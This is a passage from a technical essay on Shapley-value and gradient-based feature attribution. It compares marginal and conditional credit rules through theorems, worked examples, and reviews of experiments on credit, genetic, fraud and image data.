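- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever the model does near $x_j$, the class must contain every way of continuing it elsewhere with two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are linear in the sense the theorem requires. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear in this sense when features are dependent, so the theorem doesn't cover them in that case. For example, in the additive bank model from the section on off-manifold attribution, the conditional credit for medium credit use changed with the payment record.

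The idea behind the proof is visible with one feature. By efficiency, its credit must be $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which contains the output at $x$ and the average output but not the slope at $x$. Let the feature be uniform on [0, 1], explain the point 0.75, and compare

$$f(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=12x(1-x)-1.5.$$

Both models return 0.75 at this point and have an average output of 0.5, so the feature gets a credit of 0.25 under both. But the slope of $f$ is 1, while the slope of $g$ is $12-24x=-6$. A small increase in the feature therefore raises an applicant's score under $f$ and lowers it under $g$.

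A feature can also get zero credit at a point where the slope is not zero. If we keep $f(x)=x$ between 0.65 and 0.85 and raise the outputs elsewhere until the overall average is 0.75, the credit at 0.75 falls from 0.25 to 0, while the slope there is still 1. The feature fills the whole interval in both examples, so the problem doesn't come from a manifold. It also doesn't come from the choice between the marginal and conditional rules, which are the same when there is only one feature.

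The gradient is the slope of the model's output at a point. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood of that point, the gradient always separates models that are sensitive to a feature from models that barely are. It can fail for larger changes, because the slope at one point doesn't determine the output further away.

### Random models and trained networks

A worst-case theorem might apply only to contrived models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider random ones. They take $f(x)=ax^n-x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and explain the point $x=1$. According to their proposition, the credit and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models if the average of $x^n$ in the reference data is between 1/2 and 1.

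This is true if the reference data have mean zero, but the stated condition alone is not enough. With mean-zero data, $n=2$ and an average square of 0.6, the credit is $0.4a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$, and their signs differ for 30% of models. With a single baseline of 0.8, whose square is 0.64, the credit is $0.36a-0.2$, and the signs differ for only 2%. How often the credit's sign misleads about the slope therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

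Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples with each, moving one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. There were two tasks:

- Recourse: does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? The test answered yes if the feature's credit was above a threshold.
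- Spurious features: does the output vary more when this feature moves than in 80% of comparison cases? The test answered yes if the size of the credit, ignoring its sign, was above a threshold.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

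The recourse test is stricter on SHAP than it needs to be. For a linear model, the marginal credit is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, so its sign depends on whether the applicant's value is above or below average. If higher income always helps, someone with a below-average income still gets a negative credit for it. A user who reads the sign as the effect of raising the feature would be wrong for about half of all applicants, but dividing the credit by $x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ would recover the weight exactly.

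This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients did better with a baseline of minimum values than with one of average values. No feature can be below its minimum, so with the minimum baseline, a linear model's credit for a feature has the same sign as the feature's weight. The experiment shows that a common way of reading SHAP values is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the values lack the information.

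The image results are also limited because the tests moved single pixels by at most a tenth of their range, while people read heatmaps by region. Changing one pixel moves the image almost straight off the data manifold, where training does little to constrain the network. The "ground truth" could therefore differ between two networks that classify every real image in the same way.

### Asking the model directly

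Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model enough times to answer it. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark that covers ten pixels. It can vary those pixels and watch the output. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs give the hospital a more than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a watermark but not for a whole photograph.

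Another reply is that SHAP was never a local method. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. Kernel SHAP's neighbourhood consists of mixtures of the explained input and other records, so there is little reason to expect its coefficients to match the model's slope at one point.

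*Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and Luxburg) proposes treating explanations as statistics of complicated functions. A mean doesn't determine a distribution either, but it is useful because people know which questions it can answer. By this standard, the theorem identifies a question that Shapley values don't answer, which is what happens if one feature changes slightly. This is still a serious criticism, because that is among the questions users ask most often.

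### Information about other predictions

Günther and colleagues ask whether the explanation of one prediction reveals anything about how the model treats other inputs (their paper has also appeared as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*). They assume the user knows only that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees with at most three levels. Seeing the model's output at $x_0$ rules out every model in the class with a different output there. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of remaining models simpler, however slightly.

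To define "simpler", they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ random inputs from the data and label each one +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. Then find the function in the class that best matches these labels. The complexity is the average quality of the best match over many such draws. It is high for a class that can fit any labels, and zero for a single fixed function, which on average matches random labels no better than chance. An explanation is informative if

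$$R_n(\text{models with this output and explanation})<R_n(\text{models with this output}).$$

An explanation can rule out some models and still not meet this definition. A decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. A zero gradient at $x_0$ therefore rules out only the trees with a split exactly there. The remaining trees can still fit coin flips just as well, so the explanation is uninformative.

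For marginal Shapley values, the answer depends on both the class of models and the data:

| Possible models | Data | Are SHAP values informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant within each cell of a known grid | Fill the whole cube | Yes, with enough points |
| Same kind of grid in two dimensions, average output zero | Lie on the diagonal | No |
| Decision trees of any depth | Have a density | No |
| Decision trees of limited depth | Have a density that is positive everywhere | Yes, with enough points |

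On the grid with data everywhere, the information comes from efficiency. Suppose a square has four equally likely cells, the output in the cell of $x_0$ is 0, and the credits sum to 0. The average output must then be 0, so the other three cells can't all have an output of 1, as they could without the explanation. The explanation therefore rules out some ways of fitting the labels.

The second row is another form of the two-copies example. We can start with any model in the class that matches the explained model's output at $x_0$, keep its outputs in the diagonal cells, and replace all its other outputs with the explained model's. Its predictions on the data stay the same, but its marginal Shapley values at $x_0$ now match the explained model's. The explanation therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions on the data that has the same output at $x_0$.

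This result requires the average output to be zero. Otherwise, the sum of the credits would reveal the average, and SHAP would be informative for the same reason as on the full grid. The division of credit between the two features, which is what people want an attribution for, is uninformative. Conditional Shapley values don't help, because either feature determines the other, so each gets $f(x_0)/2$, which anyone can calculate from the output alone.

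A defender of marginal Shapley values could reply that the definition ignores the information they provide about the model's outputs off the diagonal. Rademacher complexity uses inputs drawn from the data, so it can't measure that information, which a bank would want if it were worried about a failing data feed.

Deep decision trees are a more general problem, because SHAP fails on them even when the data fill the whole space. A marginal Shapley value at $x_0$ depends on the average output and on outputs at inputs that share at least one entry with $x_0$. With continuous features, a random record almost never shares an entry with $x_0$. A tree of unlimited depth can give each sampled record its own tiny region and fit any labels there, while its outputs elsewhere remain free enough to match the required credits.

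The same argument applies to additive models whose components are deep trees. Marginal values recover the components of such models exactly, which is one of the best arguments for them. But if a component can jump at any point, we can't infer its value for high credit use from its value for medium use.

A tree with at most $K$ levels has at most $2^K$ regions with constant output. If fitting the coin-flip labels takes all of them, the tree can hardly adjust its average output to match the credits. SHAP is then informative because it rules out some trees that fit the labels. However, someone with access to a shallow tree could read it directly and would hardly need SHAP.

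Even a tiny reduction in complexity counts under this definition, but the definition is still strict for an applicant who wants only a breakdown of her own score. SHAP can correctly break down an additive score without revealing how the model treats anyone else. That breakdown is of limited use for contesting a decision, however, because she can't use it to predict what the model would do with a slightly different application.

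In a follow-up, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) address the gap between what explanations appear to convey and what they provide. They note that interpreting an explanation correctly often takes expert knowledge, because it does not mean what people would intuitively expect.

Their earlier paper suggests adding a guarantee to the explanation. A gradient alone is uninformative when the class contains all differentiable functions, even with a fixed bound on their slopes, because the function may change direction right next to $x_0$. It becomes informative if the provider also guarantees that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of $x_0$. The theorem assumes that the data fill the space. On a smooth manifold, such a guarantee would still help predict outputs for nearby real inputs, but mainly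 through the tangent part of the gradient.

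## What experiments say about the choice

Defenders of marginal and conditional Shapley values disagree about what an explanation is for, which no measurement can settle. But part of their dispute is factual, and experiments can show which rule better serves a stated purpose, how much retraining the model changes the credits, and whether people make better decisions with one kind of explanation. A comparison is informative only if either rule could have lost, and several published comparisons don't meet that condition.

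### The model or the data

A bank that wants to know which entries its model uses could choose a rule by changing applicants' entries and checking which rule's credits best predict the change in the score. A biologist who wants to know which genes influence a disease needs a different test, on data with known causes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues ran one experiment of each kind in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*.

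For the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features twice, by marginal and by conditional Shapley value. Then they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default, which a logistic regression computes as a weighted sum of the features. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

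The marginal ranking could not have lost. In a weighted sum, setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly the feature's marginal credit. Ranking by marginal credit therefore gives the largest possible drop at every step. Suppose the log odds are $x_1+0.6x_3$, all features have mean 0 and variance 1, and an unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. For an applicant with the value 1 everywhere, the credits are:

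| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Drop after one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues explain their result in the same way. Their experiment confirms that marginal values describe how a linear model responds to changes in single features, but a flexible model would be a fairer test. In a flexible model, a marginal credit averages a feature's effect over many settings of the other features, so it can differ from the effect of any one change. When Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks, SHAP did about as well as random guessing at identifying which way to move a feature. An applicant also can't set one feature to its average without affecting others. For example, paying off a debt changes the debt-to-income ratio.

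The second experiment used gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen, Janizek and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 activities plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model and ranked all the genes by average absolute credit. A random ranking would place about four of the 40 causal genes in the first hundred. The marginal and conditional rankings both did better, and the conditional one included more causal genes at every position in the list.

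Either rule could have done worse here. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, and it may keep the wrong one. If it does, the marginal rule gives the true cause no credit, while the conditional rule gives it a share because its activity helps predict that of the gene Lasso kept. But the conditional rule also credits correlated genes that have no effect on the response.

Changing the model worked about as well as changing the attribution rule. Chen, Janizek and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which also penalises the squares of the weights and so divides weight among correlated genes. Marginal values for the Elastic Net model recovered about as many causal genes as conditional values for the Lasso model. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. In the two-copies example, Elastic Net gives both columns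 the same weight, so the marginal rule gives them equal credit. The biologist can therefore train an Elastic Net to spread credit among correlated genes and still use the simpler marginal rule to explain it.

Both models were linear, and the drug response was simulated, so the result may not carry over to neural networks or to real responses. No ranking could have distinguished a causal gene from an exact copy of it. To tell them apart, the biologist would have to alter the two genes separately in a laboratory.

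### Noise from the estimator

Suppose the bank explains the model's output for the same applicant twice and gives the features different credit each time. The software may have estimated the same quantity from two different random samples, or the bank may have retrained the model in between. Only a difference caused by retraining is relevant to whether credit should describe one trained model or all equally good ones.

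The two-copies example shows how the two causes differ. Marginal credits depend on each feature's average in the background data, the records that supply the missing entries. With 100 randomly chosen records, this average has a standard error of 0.029, so the credits of 1.5 and −1 for the model $3x_1-2x_2$ have standard errors of 0.087 and 0.058. Using 1,600 records would cut both errors to a quarter. But retraining might produce the model $x_2$, with credits of 0 and 0.5, and more background data would not reduce the difference between the two models' credits.

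In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the variation due to training from the variation due to the estimator by varying each random seed while holding the other fixed. They used five types of model, four datasets and 100 background records, with five runs for each comparison. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while rerunning the estimator changed them more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 records each.

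The largest estimator effects came from a transformer network trained on credit records. The top feature differed between two runs for the same model and applicant in 42.9% of comparisons, and the top three features differed in 49%. With 1,600 background records, the top three differed in 19%. On the diabetes data, which had only eight features, using all 313 training records reduced the variation to zero after rounding. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours to explain 9,000 applicants with 100 background records, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the background data, 1,600 records would take under three minutes per applicant, which would be practical for a bank explaining a disputed decision.

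The opening example is a loan applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. No feature ranked in this applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs. This is unusual, because the median applicant in the same dataset had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

Stable estimates can also be wrong. One popular shortcut replaces the background data with 100 cluster centres, which greatly reduces the variation between runs. On the large credit dataset, however, the top three features differed from those found with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with 100 randomly chosen records.

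Hwang and colleagues also compared marginal with conditional estimates on 79 patients from the diabetes data. They kept each model fixed and ran each estimator five times:

| Model | Rule | Leading feature differed | Same top three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Conditional | 5.2% | 85.7% |
| Transformer | Marginal | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Simple neural network | Conditional | 5.8% | 82.2% |
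| Simple neural network | Marginal | 9.0% | 80.1% |

The conditional estimates varied less, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning. The conditional estimator drew 1,000 random samples, while the marginal one used 100 background records. With all 313 records, the marginal estimates would hardly have varied.

Because the models stayed fixed, the table also can't show which rule is more stable after retraining. A test would train many equally accurate models, use enough samples that repeated runs agree, and compare the credits across models. Exact conditional values are equal for models that agree on all the data, so the open question is how estimated values behave when models agree only approximately.

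### Rankings that flip on retraining

Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, address retraining in a preprint from May 2026. Their theorem, described earlier, is that if the order of feature importance differs between equally good models, no ranking of features by overall importance can both match every model and order every pair of features. They call a ranking that orders every pair "complete", a usage unrelated to the efficiency axiom.

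Caraker and colleagues also misstate an earlier theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with both completeness, in the sense of efficiency, and linearity can be no better than guessing at how a model responds to a local change. Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that no method can have both properties, but marginal Shapley values do. The error doesn't affect their new theorem, which follows directly from its definitions.

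Caraker and colleagues argue that if two features are interchangeable in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher. Two independently trained models then disagree about the order with probability $2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. They report a disagreement rate of 48% on a breast-cancer dataset.

They then apply the coin-flip figure to income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model, where the correlation is about 0.7 to 0.85. This doesn't follow, because the two features need not be interchangeable. Suppose a regression has true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and noise with variance 1. The variance formula used earlier for nearly redundant features gives a standard error of $\sqrt{10/n}$ for the estimated difference between the weights, where $n$ is the number of records. With 100 records,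 the regression ranks the two features in the wrong order 26% of the time, and two samples disagree on the order 39% of the time. With 10,000 records, the true gap of 0.2 is more than six standard errors, so reversals practically never happen. Refitting the regression to the same records gives the same weights every time. Boosted trees and neural networks may behave worse, but that has to be measured for each model.

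Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and report instability in 68% of them. In the abstract they call this "attribution instability", but in the introduction they claim that the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets. The second claim is much stronger, because a dataset with 30 features has 435 pairs of features whose ranks could swap, and two features that hardly matter can swap without affecting anyone's conclusions.

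They call 68% a lower bound because the survey had only 32% power at a 10% threshold, so it would miss many cases of mild instability. But the figure is a lower bound only if false alarms are also rare. In addition, public datasets are not a random sample of the datasets in use.

Their recommended check measures how well one knows the average order of two features, not how often individual models disagree about it. One trains several models and labels a pair of features unstable if the average difference in importance is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error shrinks as the number of models grows, so the label depends on how many one trains. If a quarter of all models reverse a pair, the check will usually label it unstable with five models and stable with 25.

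As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average each feature's importance over many trained models, a method called DASH. They say that 25 or more models bring the flip rate below 1%. If the differences are normally distributed, this holds for pairs whose average gap is at least half the standard deviation between models. Two single models would order such a pair differently about 42% of the time. For interchangeable features the average gap is zero, so the averages are equally likely to come out in either order, no matter how many models are trained. DASH therefore has to report a tie for them.

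A tie correctly describes what the data support, but it is wrong as an explanation of why the model $x_1$ rejected an applicant, because that model ignores the second column. Caraker and colleagues say that DASH describes the whole class of models and leaves the deployed model unchanged. The average also depends on how the models were trained. In the two-copies example, starting weights that favour $x_1$ would give $x_1$ more credit even after averaging.

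Caraker and colleagues also claim that conditional values have the same problem when features have equal causal effects. The claim is false for exact copies, because both features get the same conditional credit under every model and there is no order to reverse. For near copies the claim can hold, but the reversal may be tiny. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, switching from the model $x_1$ to $x_2$ reverses the order under both rules, but it changes each conditional credit by only 0.01 and each marginal credit by 1. A test of whether conditional values are more stable should therefore compare the sizes of the changes as well as the order.

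### Fraud analysts and other reviewers

A study could also support a rule by finding that people make better decisions with the credit it assigns than with another kind of credit, or with none. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, looked for such an effect among 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

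The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Participants saw a risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest credits, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They chose "risk" or "no risk", said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. All eight versions of Shapley values used the same screen layout, so only the credits differed.

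The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight versions. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and the ratios for clarity compare it with the average explanation. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Rule for missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each missing feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
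| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Baseline of average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Conditional values raised confidence the most. The version that draws each missing feature separately was the clearest to participants, although it ignores all dependence between features and so produces even more impossible combinations than the marginal rule does.

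Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason for concern, but it isn't direct evidence of automation bias. Direct evidence would be that people follow wrong scores more often when they see an explanation.

The accuracy result also doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm from either rule. The 95% intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors, run from about 0.68 to 1.44 for conditional values and from about 0.53 to 1.09 for marginal values. The main analysis compares each rule with a no-explanation condition and doesn't compare the two rules with each other.

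The researchers also needed to produce explanations within milliseconds, so they trained a neural network to predict the credits for each rule. It found the correct leading feature in 80% of cases for marginal values but only 63% for conditional ones. Participants in the conditional condition therefore often saw credits that differed from the fully calculated ones. The study left out causal values and methods such as ManifoldShap because they were too slow for the intended use.

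The tasks were poorly suited to showing the strengths of either rule. Marginal values should help someone find out which input a model relies on, for example before a data feed fails. Conditional values should help someone notice that other columns reveal an applicant's sex, as in Frye and colleagues' census experiment. A study that gave people these two tasks, with accurate credits and strongly dependent features, could show whether either rule helps with the task it should suit.

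### Scores that remove features

Most comparisons score explanations automatically, without human participants. A deletion test, like the one Yeh and colleagues ran on ImageNet, removes features in order of credit and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the features back. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still describes these tests as common practice, and scores each heatmap by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

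But a model can't run on an input with missing entries, so these tests need a replacement value, just as Shapley values do. Their results depend on that replacement, so they can't independently settle the choice between the marginal and conditional rules. At the point (1, 1) in the two-copies example, deleting $x_1$ by setting it to its mean creates the impossible input (0.5, 1). The model, which outputs $x_1$, then returns 0.5, while deleting $x_2$ leaves the output at 1. An explanation that ranks $x_1$ first, as the marginal rule does, therefore scores better. Filling in the deleted feature from its conditional distribution would instead keep the output at 1 until both features were deleted, so neither ranking would score better.

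Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is not the Hooker of the permutation study described earlier.) When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such inputs.

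They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for several shares. A faster loss of accuracy counts in the heatmap's favour.

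Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features. On three sets of photographs, heatmaps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two other methods, one that averages the squares of noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did much better.

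Retraining removes the mismatch between training and test images, but the test then measures a new network instead of the one to be explained. As noted earlier for permutation importance, retraining makes exact copies look useless, so the test doesn't reward even a correct explanation of the model $x_1$. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone, and suggest looking for a sudden drop as the removed share grows. Such a drop shows that the group of redundant features matters, but not how to divide credit within it, which is where the marginal and conditional rules differ.

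ROAR has another weakness when used on images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in scores from ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A score may therefore partly reflect how blurred a heatmap is, regardless of how well the heatmap explains the network.

Tests that don't retrain the model remain sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the baseline used for insertion and deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output on the particular series of altered images used in the test. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led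 to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

The fraud-analyst study also computed deletion and insertion scores, averaged over its datasets and models. Marginal and conditional values both scored 0.16 on deletion, where lower is better, and scored 0.75 and 0.77 respectively on insertion, where higher is better. These differences are far smaller than the reported spread of about 0.1. The baseline of zeros had the best deletion score, 0.11, although participants had rated it the most confusing of the eight versions.
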